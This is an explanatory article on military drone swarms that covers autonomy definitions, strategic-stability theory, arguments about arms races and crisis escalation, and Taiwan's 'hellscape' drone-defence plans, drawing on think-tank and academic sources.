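# Military drone swarms: test programmes, collaborative behaviour and strategic stability

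## What a drone swarm is and what strategic stability means

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, in the air, on land or at sea, that exchange information and coordinate their actions towards a shared objective. For example, if ten drones are searching a stretch of coast and one crashes, the other nine divide its share among themselves. Drones in a light show are not a swarm in this sense, because each flies a route programmed before take-off and the rest do not adjust if one drops out. Armed forces want swarms because one person could direct many vehicles and the group could keep working through losses. The United States, China and several other states have tested such groups since the mid-2010s. Analysts disagree about whether swarms make war between major powers more likely, less likely or neither.

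### Swarms, salvos and single-operator control

The nine surviving drones show collaborative behaviour, which means that drones change what they are doing in response to one another, for example by dividing tasks or replacing a lost member. News reports often use "swarm" for any large number of drones in the sky, whether or not they collaborate. A salvo is many weapons launched together that do not coordinate after launch. Tyler Jackson, a US Air Force officer writing for CEPA, an American think tank on European security, puts Russia's mass attacks on Ukraine in this category. He writes that numerous one-way attack drones head for a single target, rather than communicating and sharing out the attack.

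A salvo can still do great damage through saturation, which means attacking with more weapons at once than the defence can engage. If an air-defence battery can handle twenty targets at a time, the twenty-first may get through whether or not it communicates with the others. A successful attack by massed drones therefore does not, by itself, show anything about swarming.

Single-operator control means one person directing many drones through software, whether or not the drones cooperate among themselves. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (RUSI, July 2026), Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, distinguishes "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation from groups of collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations by themselves. He judges that current technology is mostly the former. Live-fire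 trials have demonstrated swarms "to an extent", but nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

Even so, one operator can now control far more drones than was once expected. Tollast recalls a 2007 study which predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems; the figure today is about 100. Much of the gain comes from planning software. With a mission-planning app, one operator or small team can send tens of fixed-wing drones on long-range strikes after far less preparation, and none of the drones needs information about the others. Tollast says it is not hard to give the drones in a salvo some ability to change route or turn back when they meet jamming. Such drones are a halfway case because they respond to the enemy, but they remain a salvo unless they also respond to each other.

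Test announcements are therefore hard to interpret. The claim "one soldier controlled 100 drones" describes the soldier's workload but does not show whether the drones cooperated.

### Who selects the target

Coordination also leaves open who decides what to attack. The usual reference point here is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in American weapons. Under its definition a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". A person who watches and can call off the attack does not take the weapon out of this class; the directive has a sub-category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, for that arrangement. (Older literature has "human operator", the wording of the 2012 version. As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new text drops "human"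 but defines an operator as a person.)

A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, should engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Within that limit, it may find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not, so a drone ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model that it comes across is an autonomous weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, while purely semi-autonomous ones do not. American policy does not require a "human in the loop" for every attack, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists the belief that it does among the myths about the directive.

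Drones' ability to coordinate is separate from their ability to select their own targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, discusses two existing weapons that illustrate the difference. The American company Anduril says that its Altius drones can recognise and track targets and hunt as a coordinated team under one operator. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage each target, which would make the Altius, as used, a semi-autonomous weapon. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars on its own, without an operator choosing the particular radar, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon. The most worrying scenarios involve a coordinated group that selects its own targets,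 and evidence that a weapon has one of these abilities is not evidence that it has the other.

The boundary is harder to apply once drones start to redistribute work. A swarm that reassigns targets among its members stays semi-autonomous only as long as a person selected every target on its list. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and the directive does not clearly settle whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so these definitions may change.

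### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race. The term comes from nuclear strategy, and people use it loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three senses distinguished by the American arms-control official Edward Warner. In the narrowest, nuclear-armed states lack incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. A wider sense is the absence of any armed conflict between such states, and the widest is peaceful and harmonious relations in general. The narrow sense remains a common starting point, for instance in PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a Russian study of how differently governments interpret the term. Much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed held that stability requires balance and symmetry, so the concept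 could not apply directly to the unequal relationship between China and the United States.

The narrow sense has two parts, arms-race stability and crisis stability. Altmann and Sauer (2017) apply both to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They take their definitions from a 1985 report on missile defence by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. Arms-race stability concerns the effect of planned deployments on "the scope and pace of the arms race". A deployment is destabilising in this sense if the other side is likely to respond and that response is likely to lead the first side to make a still larger deployment.

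Crisis stability is the degree to which the characteristics of the forces "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons" in a crisis. The Office of Technology Assessment counts a weapon as destabilising if it would add significant incentives to attack, particularly before leaders have had time to collect reliable information and weigh their options. Crisis stability depends on the gap between the results of striking first and striking second, because a smaller gap means that each side loses less by waiting.

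Suppose, for illustration, that a leader expects losses of 100 if the enemy strikes first, 60 if his own side does, and none if both hold back. Waiting is the better choice unless he puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60 per cent. If a new weapon lets him destroy more of the enemy's forces before they can be used, his expected losses from striking first might fall to 30. The threshold then drops to 30 per cent, so a much weaker fear of attack is enough to make striking first look prudent. The leader also knows that his opponent can make the same calculation, which raises his estimate of the danger. The economist Thomas Schelling described this loop in 1960 as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

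Missiles carrying several warheads are the standard example. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles, all in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything can target only 50 silos this way, leaving himself with no missiles and his enemy with 50. If every missile carries ten warheads that can fly to separate targets, 20 missiles are enough to target all 100 silos, and the attacker still has 80. Each side starts with the same number of missiles in both cases, but only in the second does striking first give an advantage.

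The Office of Technology Assessment cited a Pentagon estimate that part of the Soviet force of SS-18s, large missiles with many warheads each, could alone destroy more than 80 per cent of American missile silos. Altmann and Sauer note that such missiles added to the pressure to "launch on warning", or fire before the enemy's warheads arrived 10 to 30 minutes after launch. Negotiators later singled out these missiles for reduction.

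A second-strike capability, the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate, discourages an enemy from striking first. The missiles and the chain of command that would order their use must both survive, and the weapons must be able to reach their targets. Submarines at sea have long been the best example, because an attacker cannot expect to find and sink most of them at once.

Drones are relevant to strategic stability even though they carry no nuclear weapons. Acton argues that a full account of strategic stability must now include conventional weapons that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its ability to operate them. He adds that fears of such weapons can do harm whether or not they are technically justified. A swarm that could not disarm a nuclear power may therefore still affect stability if that power thinks it could.

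Acton also treats the two parts of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its nuclear forces might use them within minutes or hours. It might instead raise their alert level, as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months it can move existing weapons, and over years it can build new ones, which the rival may well read as preparation for an attack. Acton agrees with the long-standing objection that politics rather than weapons is the main cause of war. He argues only that once relations are badly strained for some other reason, it is better if no state feels pressure to shoot first.

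### Deterrence and inadvertent escalation

Deterrence means discouraging an attack, and it comes in two forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens damaging retaliation, and a second-strike capability is its purest example. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. A country that could sink most of an invasion fleet before it landed would be practising denial, even if it could not hurt the invader at home. Most hopes that drone swarms will deter attacks rest on denial. Whether a weapon deters by punishment or by denial does not, by itself, determine its effect on crisis stability. Drones that could stop a fleet at sea might also be able to wreck it in harbour, and if that is far easier, their owner has a reason to attack before the fleet sails.

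Inadvertent escalation is a rise in violence that follows from an action not meant to cause it. Unlike the first-strike problem, it does not require any leader to decide that a bigger war is the better option. If one side bombs a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, and that radar also gives warning of nuclear attack, the other side may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Preparations can have the same effect. CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, observes that seemingly routine steps to ready forces for a possible war can interfere with political steps to prevent one. Moving missiles out of their bases makes them harder to destroy, which strengthens second-strike capability, but to a nervous observer it also looks like preparation to fire.

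Analysts hold three main positions on how swarms affect strategic stability. Pessimists such as Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous swarms to set off an arms race, make surprise attack more tempting and let crises run out of control. A second group thinks swarms strengthen deterrence, mainly by giving defenders a cheap way to make an invasion fail. Sceptics expect swarms to change less than either group claims. The disagreement is partly about facts. Analysts disagree about whether tests have shown drones cooperating or merely one operator directing many, and whether a swarm can overwhelm defences that would stop an ordinary salvo. They also disagree about whether small drones could find or disable nuclear forces, and whether machines reacting to one another faster than people can follow might start a fight that neither government had chosen.

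## The argument that swarms make crises and surprise attack more likely

The fullest statement of the pessimistic position is the 2017 article by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which has called for regulation of military robots. They write about autonomous weapons in general but give swarms a central part in arms races, crises and surprise attack.

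In 2017, autonomous weapons could still be described as "not yet operational", apart from defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, but that description is now out of date. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, probably the first deaths of this kind. The article calls the drones a swarm, but the deaths are evidence only that the drones chose their own targets, which is a separate ability from cooperating.

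### Why one deployment might prompt others

The arms-race argument begins with speed. A remotely controlled drone has to send data to an operator and wait for a reply, so a drone that decides for itself reacts sooner. It also keeps working when the enemy jams the link. Altmann and Sauer infer that competition will push armed forces to hand over to machines decisions they would rather keep. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except against things too fast for humans to react to. He added that the country might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

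Altmann and Sauer's next premise is that rivals could easily acquire autonomous weapons too. Nuclear weapons require special ores, centrifuges and a large state programme, whereas autonomy is mostly software, which costs almost nothing to copy and which hackers can steal. Civilian industry makes much of the hardware. The laser sensors used in self-driving cars, for example, had recently fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Altmann and Sauer therefore think that any country able to develop armed, remotely controlled drones could obtain autonomous weapons of some military value. States or armed groups that cared little about reliability or the laws of war could manage with cruder ones.

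They conclude that others would very probably follow because they could do so easily. But a state that can build a weapon may not want it. And under the Office of Technology Assessment's definition, a race is destabilising only if others imitate the first side and their response leads it to deploy still more.

There is some evidence for the first half of the argument, that swarms would set off an arms race. Germany kept its military drones unarmed until April 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it reconsider. In September 2026, *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) urged the alliance to adopt swarms quickly because Ukraine already uses them, but Ukraine is a partner, so this is not quite an arms race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how each side's drone deployments in the Russia-Ukraine war put immediate pressure on the other to respond, and how jamming added a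 reason to make drones autonomous. It presents the war as an illustration of competitive pressure and not as proof. The two countries were also already fighting, so their behaviour is a poor guide to whether swarms would set off a race in peacetime.

The Taiwan Strait is a closer match. The Diplomat (2025) described three programmes advancing at once: American plans for a "hellscape" of drones in the strait, a Chinese jet-powered mothership called the Jiu Tian, and Taiwan's own drone strategy. It warned that the race might cause the crisis each side wanted to prevent. The programmes were largely plans and expected dates, and each government had reasons to arm that were unrelated to swarms.

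### How easily swarms spread

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, offers more direct evidence on copying. His *A Plague on the Horizon* (2024) lists eleven states with swarm programmes: Armenia, China, France, India, Israel, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and the United States. Many more could join them. A 2020 survey found 38 states with armed drone programmes and 28 more developing them, and Kallenborn argues that turning those drones into swarms depends mainly on software that would fit on a thumb drive.

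Students can build simple swarms. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn recalls that a team at the US Naval Postgraduate School built a swarm of fifty aircraft from commercial parts about a decade ago and linked them over Wi-Fi. Engineering students at MIT designed Perdix, the small drone that the Pentagon flew as a swarm in 2016. In February 2024 the Russian manufacturer Geoscan released a kit of ten quadcopters for practising collective navigation and search.

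Advanced swarms can be expensive. The US Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany its fighters, to be able to swarm, and estimates of their price range from $20.5 million to $27.5 million each. Even cheap drones need factories, transport and maintenance crews, and by one estimate Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Some states may also decide against swarming because an enemy can jam the messages between drones and one drone's mistake can spread to the rest. Kallenborn expects basic swarms to reach many countries and sophisticated ones to spread erratically, over years or decades.

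Restricting computer chips would do little to slow this down. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) compares the onboard computer of the V-Bat, an American drone that can swarm, with the US limits on chip exports. The computer performs 100 trillion operations a second, and the export threshold cited in the paper was 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. According to Vision of Humanity, the website of the Global Peace Index, Russia has since fielded a munition, the V2U, that uses Nvidia chips of the same family as the V-Bat's to identify targets without an operator. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that helps cheap drones cooperate can matter more strategically than a far more powerful general-purpose one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think good military training data will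 be scarcer than chips.

Events in 2026 supported the warning about theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that hackers, whom the American AI company links to Russian espionage, stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also describes a small group of Russian freelancers who were using Anthropic's coding tool to write software for an autonomous attack swarm. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the developers claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify, and the company blocked their accounts. The software was still in development, and writing it is only part of the work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) concludes that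 AI models are easing the shortage of expert programmers, but that materials and manufacturing equipment remain a constraint for now.

### Opposing swarms in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer describe a crisis in which two rivals fear war and have swarms close to each other. If one swarm attacked, the other would have a split second to evade or shoot back before it began losing drones. Data could take up to a few seconds to travel between a swarm and its operator, who might then need a few minutes to think. Each side would therefore have to let software decide, and the software might fire in response to something that was not an attack, such as sunlight that looked like a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or a failed component. The other side's software would then detect real shots and return fire.

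Neither side could rule this out by testing, because the outcome depends on both programs and each side can only guess at the other's. In a harmless example from 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other's price for an out-of-print biology textbook and pushed it to $23.7 million within weeks. If, for illustration, one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 per cent more, each round of adjustment raises both prices by nearly 24 per cent. Thirty rounds turn $40 into about $24,000, although either rule would look sensible if tested against a fixed price.

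In the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices in New York collapsed until automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. High-speed trading programs played an essential part. The crash supports the claim that programs can together produce a result nobody wanted, faster than people can step in. Altmann and Sauer point out that the military case lacks this safeguard, since no authority stands over two hostile states as an exchange does over its traders.

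The analogy is also weak because trading programs buy and sell all day, whereas a government can keep a swarm on patrol for months without giving it permission to fire. The crash therefore illustrates what could happen after both sides have delegated the decision to fire, but not whether they would delegate it in a crisis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the comparison, adding that a market crash costs only money. Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, likewise warns that nobody can predict how AI weapons will interact. The evidence for runaway interaction still comes from markets, not from armed swarms.

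Altmann and Sauer's other analogy is with the false alarms of the Cold War, when both superpowers several times received mistaken indications of nuclear attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused one, and training tapes accidentally fed into the warning system caused another. Each time people found the error and held back. They had time to check because even ballistic missiles took minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, and after the Cuban Missile Crisis Moscow and Washington also had a hotline. Swarms facing each other at close range would leave no time for such checks.

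The Cold War comparison applies well to faulty sensors, since there is no reason to expect a drone's cameras to be more reliable than a national warning system. It applies less well to the pressure to fire. A Cold War leader who waited too long risked losing the missiles needed to retaliate, while a commander who waits for confirmation before letting a swarm shoot risks losing drones, which Altmann and Sauer expect to be cheap and disposable. The pressure would be greater if the swarm were protecting an aircraft carrier or a missile base. Even then, political leaders would have some time to decide what to do after a mistaken exchange between drones, which they would not have after a mistaken nuclear launch.

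Altmann and Sauer also accept that the escalation they describe requires both sides to have autonomous weapons, so it would not occur against an opponent who has none. The crisis argument therefore depends on the arms-race argument that swarms will spread to rivals. Small drones store little energy and cannot stay far from base for long, so the danger would be greatest where rival forces already operate near each other or where larger craft carry the drones forward.

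### The temptation to attack first

Altmann and Sauer give three reasons why swarms might also make leaders more willing to start a war on purpose. First, uncrewed weapons keep an attacker's soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political risk of using force, especially in a democracy; they cite a 2016 wargame in support. Second, small drones can be cheap enough to be expendable. Third, a swarm is hard to stop because it can attack from many directions at once and continue after losing members. Each small drone might carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, which would be enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna.

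They concede that none of these features is new by itself and that a low price does not necessarily make anyone more likely to use a weapon. But they claim that together the features create a strong incentive to attack first.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who are machine-learning researchers, argue that voters tolerate a war more readily when few of their own soldiers die in it. This makes it politically easier to invade a weak opponent. It also makes small clashes between equals more likely, and some of those may grow. Better technology does not solve the problem, because more capable machines let an attacker risk fewer soldiers. Total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people, because there might be more wars. Unlike the mechanism that involves two facing swarms, this one works even when only one side has the weapons. However, it applies to all uncrewed weapons, and swarms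 add to it only by letting a state replace more of its soldiers.

Lower casualties do not necessarily make a frightened leader quicker to attack. In the earlier example, a leader who would lose 100 if struck first and 60 if he struck first had reason to attack once the chance of an enemy attack passed 60 per cent. If drones halve both losses, to 50 and 30, that threshold stays the same. But suppose he also hopes to gain something worth 40 by attacking. An attack would have left him 20 worse off than peace with the old losses, but would leave him 10 better off with the new ones, so he has a reason to attack even an enemy he does not fear. Lower casualties therefore matter most for wars of choice. For swarms to make pre-emption more attractive as well, they must reduce the losses from striking first by a larger proportion than the losses from being struck first.

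The argument depends on whether swarms favour the attacker, and analysts disagree. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, supports swarms and observes that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces for an attack. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) argues that swarms can restore the offence when commanders have a clear concept for using them. If he is right, the pessimists' case gains some support. But an advantage in attacking would not necessarily make it better to attack first. A swarm that can break through a defended line on the tenth day of a war gives its owner no reason to start the war, unless the first strike would destroy forces that the enemy could otherwise have used.

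*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the war in Ukraine. It argues that cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armoured attacks extremely expensive, and that this advantage for defenders is stabilising. It also says that arms races have been most dangerous within existing rivalries, such as the current one between the United States and China. Its overall assessment is that military AI competition will probably intensify, but that the resulting rise in the risk of great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

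Once a war has begun, cheap weapons may gradually make escalation more likely. Dar (2026), in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, draws on the war in Ukraine, Iran's regional strategy and recent crises between India and Pakistan. Dar argues that when cheap weapons repeatedly force a defender to use up expensive ones, the defender's stocks shrink, its leaders have less time to decide and they may become more willing to escalate. The mechanism applies mainly to long conventional wars, and ordinary salvos, not only swarms, would produce it.

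### Perceived threats to nuclear forces

Some of these objections are weaker if a swarm can cause a crisis without working as claimed. This is the main contribution of James Johnson, a scholar of international relations. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Johnson (2020) argues that military AI's effect on stability will depend as much on what governments believe it can do as on what it can do. In his view, AI adds to two older trends, the increasing speed of war and the growing ability of conventional weapons to threaten nuclear forces, rather than creating the danger by itself. He sketches four nuclear-related missions for swarms, but holds that even a swarm incapable of a disarming strike would be destabilising if the other side thought such a strike feasible.

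The effect would be strongest on the weaker of two nuclear powers, which has fewer missiles or submarines to spare. If its rival has swarms that could strip away its air defences, and perhaps others that protect the rival's own launch sites, the weaker state may fear that its deterrent will soon be useless. In a crisis, it might then feel it must use its weapons before it loses them. Short of that, it could prepare to launch on warning, abandon a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, or automate more of its nuclear forces. Johnson gives the example of American underwater drones ordered to hunt only China's conventionally armed attack submarines. Chinese commanders might still fear for their small fleet of nuclear-missile submarines, because they could not be sure of the drones' purpose.

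In their introduction to the essay collection *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) make much of the same argument about new technology in general. They warn that widespread sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons may together put mobile nuclear forces at risk, and that shorter decision times make misperception more likely.

In Johnson's thesis, as in Acton's similar view, the argument depends on what particular governments believe, which is hard to establish from outside. Fear of losing weapons also doesn't make it sensible to use them, since a weaker state that fired first would invite retaliation from a stronger one. Johnson acknowledges that testing the submarine example would require a better understanding of how Chinese strategists view their own forces and the risk of escalation.

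## The argument that swarms strengthen deterrence

Supporters of drone swarms think the low price and expendability that worry Altmann and Sauer are most useful to a weaker country trying to stop an invasion. Their main example is Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and is prepared to take by force.

An invader has to bring soldiers, vehicles and fuel within range of the defender's weapons, and cheap drones let the defender attack far more of them than expensive missiles would. Small drones are also hard to destroy in a first strike, because they need no runways and the defender can hide their launchers in cities, forests or the backs of pickup trucks. Factories can replace drones much faster than they can replace warships or fighter jets. If the drones would survive a surprise attack, the attacker gains little from surprise, which helps crisis stability, and if they would also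 stop the invasion, the attacker has little reason to start one.

Global Security Review's *The Swarm Matrix* (2026) calls this "swarm deterrence" and says it requires a country to be able to spread out thousands of drones without relying on large bases, launch them from hidden mobile launchers, make them from ordinary commercial parts, and keep making them under bombardment. Wartime production would be especially hard for Taiwan, because China could blockade the island, whereas Ukraine can bring in parts overland from friendly countries.

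### The hellscape concept

"Hellscape" began as an American idea for filling the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invades. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) dates the US Pacific command's first use of the word to August 2023, when the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable drones. The most quoted version came in 2024 from Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads that command. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) recounts that he told the Washington Post he wanted to use "classified capabilities" to make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month". This would give him time to bring up everything else, so in this version the drones have to delay the invasion but need not defeat it alone.

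Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue in *Hellscape for Taiwan* (2026) that the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. Most American drones would have to come from far away, so they would need a longer range, cost more and be fewer. Taiwan could launch small, cheap drones from its own coast. Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to be able to defeat a landing without American help.

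Their plan exploits the difficulty of landing an army from the sea. The strait is about 170 km wide, and by one estimate China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the 156,115 the Allies landed in Normandy on the first day. Chinese ships would have to cross repeatedly, so disabling a transport for several days would also delay the troops it was due to carry next. A drone may be able to do this by wrecking the ship's radar or radios, without sinking it.

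China would probably open the war by cutting Taiwan's networks and launching thousands of air and missile strikes. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue against trying to stop most of this bombardment, because Taiwan would quickly run out of interceptors. They would instead have drone crews hide, keep moving and wait for the Chinese fleet.

The drones' attack would begin about 80 km from the coast. Underwater drones would probably strike first, followed by explosive drone boats and long-range attack drones, mixed with decoys and a few cruise missiles. They would damage ships, scatter the formation and make it use up its defensive missiles. Between 40 and 5 km out, the large transports would stop and release landing craft, which carry little more than guns for defence. Drones would lay sea mines to slow these craft, replace the mines China cleared, and attack in groups of 15 to 20 from several directions.

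The landing craft might cross the last 5 km in about ten minutes, in waves of roughly 20. Soldiers on shore could then see them and aim small drones by eye. Ukrainian companies already make a simple device that keeps a drone flying towards a target the operator has marked, even if jamming cuts the radio link. On the beach, mines would block the exits while small drones attacked the troops stuck behind them.

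Much of this would be a salvo attack rather than swarming. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect heavy jamming, so the drones farthest out would need only the fleet's rough position and would attack any ship that their own sensors found. This would waste some weapons on unimportant ships, but the drones would not need to communicate with each other. They would be autonomous weapons under the American directive.

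An older American version of the argument depends more on collaboration between drones. In TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, published in 2022, David Ochmanek of the RAND Corporation described simulations that favoured large numbers of cheap drones flying as autonomous swarms. They would share data over a mesh network, in which each drone passes on messages for the others. A 2020 RAND report had proposed using hundreds of networked drones to guide American long-range missiles to the invasion fleet. Sharing data is essential in that role because the drones are mainly used to find ships for other weapons to hit.

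Pettyjohn and Campbell also calculate that a single raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, whereas the drones alone would hit two or three. China has more than 140 major warships, not counting transports. If every raid did equally well, damaging 100 ships would take 1,000 drones and 500 cruise missiles, or between 3,300 and 5,000 drones without missiles. Later raids might do better as the ships ran out of interceptors, or worse as China found the launchers.

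Ukraine's war at sea also suggests that drones work best alongside missiles. According to The Diplomat, long-range cruise missile strikes on ships in port accounted for about half of the major Russian vessels Ukraine destroyed. Two anti-ship missiles sank the cruiser Moskva. Weapons used at sea need longer range and larger warheads than those used on a land front, which makes it harder to keep their cost down. Pettyjohn and Campbell partly avoid this problem by setting much of the fighting close to shore.

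### Conditions and doubts in the 2024 study

Pettyjohn, Campbell and Hannah Dennis reached a more cautious conclusion in 2024, in CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait*. They studied the use of drones in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, compiled data on military drone transfers since 1995, and ran a tabletop exercise on how each side might use drones in a war over Taiwan. The exercise was meant to generate ideas, not to test whether drones would stop an invasion.

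The study found that drones had changed warfare gradually, and had helped most by finding targets for artillery and other weapons. Drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan. If China had invaded in 2024, it would have been better placed to use drones than the United States or Taiwan, because it had a large, varied fleet of fairly cheap ones and a much shorter distance to cover.

To close that gap, the United States would need long-range drones that were "good enough", so that it could afford to lose many. Some would need simple autonomy for attacking ships. Taiwan would need to make its own short- and medium-range drones in bulk, and both would need much better defences against Chinese drones. CNAS suggests that Washington consider storing smaller drones on Taiwan in advance, since delivering them once fighting had begun would be dangerous and would tie up scarce transport. Storing them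 there also carries a political risk, which CNAS leaves Washington to weigh against the problems of delivering them later.

The study treats Ukraine as both a model and a warning. Ukraine repeatedly invented new ways of using drones, but Russia adapted and expanded production beyond what Ukraine could match. A defender that relies on clever software may therefore quickly lose its advantage to an opponent that can produce more drones.

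### Taiwan's plans in 2026

By 2026 the "hellscape" had become largely a Taiwanese project. The Wall Street Journal's *See the Drone 'Hellscape' That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (December 2026) describes a planned ring of air, surface and underwater drones around the island. Raymond Greene, the top American diplomat in Taipei, had called in July for a "hornet's nest" of all three types.

Taiwan's government and main opposition party both wanted more drones but disagreed about how to fund them. Blanchard (2026) reports in *Taiwan needs a 'hornet's nest' of drones to deter conflict* that President Lai Ching-te had asked for T$1.25 trillion ($40 billion) in extra defence spending. In May the opposition-controlled parliament passed two-thirds of it and reserved the money for American arms. The government then proposed a separate T$210 billion package for surveillance drones, coastal attack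 drones and small drone boats, to run until the end of 2031. The main opposition party proposed up to T$240 billion over six years from the ordinary budget.

Pettyjohn and Campbell put Taiwan's output in early 2026 at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a target of 180,000 a year by 2028. Taiwan avoids Chinese parts, which raises its costs. In August the Indian newspaper Patrika (2026) reported a goal of 100,000 drones a month by 2030, at least 120 times the early-2026 output. One could not tell from that total how many drones had the range to reach ships 80 km away.

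Taiwan's armed forces also have to learn how to use drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that publicly known official thinking assigned them mainly to surveillance and short-range attacks on troops and vehicles, and did not mention drone boats. The July spending package partly addresses this criticism by including drone boats. Work on swarms is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* reported that Taiwan had completed flight simulations and was working towards trials over the sea.

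Those swarms are meant to counter "grey-zone" tactics, which are hostile acts short of open war. A plan to sink an invasion fleet does little to prevent such acts. *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (July 2026) finds Taiwan better prepared for a full invasion than for grey-zone pressure, and argues that this makes invasion less appealing to Beijing. It also describes a growing pattern of suspected sabotage of undersea cables. Successful denial might therefore shift Chinese pressure towards grey-zone tactics without ending it.

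### Could the preparations bring on the war?

The Diplomat's warning that the drone race might cause a crisis rests partly on what it calls a "capability window paradox". If Taiwan's drones will make an invasion much harder in a few years, China has a reason to invade before they are ready. According to the article, the drones would approach full effectiveness in 2025 or 2026. China did not invade in those years, but this is weak evidence against the argument because Taiwan was still far from its production targets. The window, if there is one, may stay open until 2028 or later.

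The same reasoning applies to any weapon that would strengthen Taiwan, including missiles and mines. It supports building up quickly or quietly as much as it supports not building up. If Taiwan stayed weak, China could also invade whenever it chose.

The Diplomat also argues that Taiwan might have to disperse and activate its drones early in a crisis so that they survived the first missiles, which Beijing could see as preparation for an attack. Observers cannot easily tell whether a concentration of drones is there to defend a stretch of water or to strike across it. This argument is more specific to drones than the window argument, but its strength depends on where Taiwan keeps them in peacetime. Taiwan has less need for a conspicuous move in a crisis if its drones are already scattered and hidden. Storing them in a few warehouses would give China both a tempting target and a warning sign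 to watch for.

Kallenborn (2023), in *Drone Swarms and Amphibious Operations*, expects swarms to help both the side making a landing and the side resisting it. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, warns that Chinese forces could launch swarms from land, ships or aircraft to attack ships in the Taiwan Strait, including any that came to Taiwan's aid. Chinese drones would also search for Taiwan's launchers. Supporters can reply that Taiwan has the easier task, because a transport ship in open water is easier to find than a launcher on a pickup truck in a city. That advantage would shrink if Chinese drones could watch the whole coast continuously, which is why Pettyjohn and Campbell pair their attack drones with air defences and decoys.

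### Showing an opponent what a swarm can do

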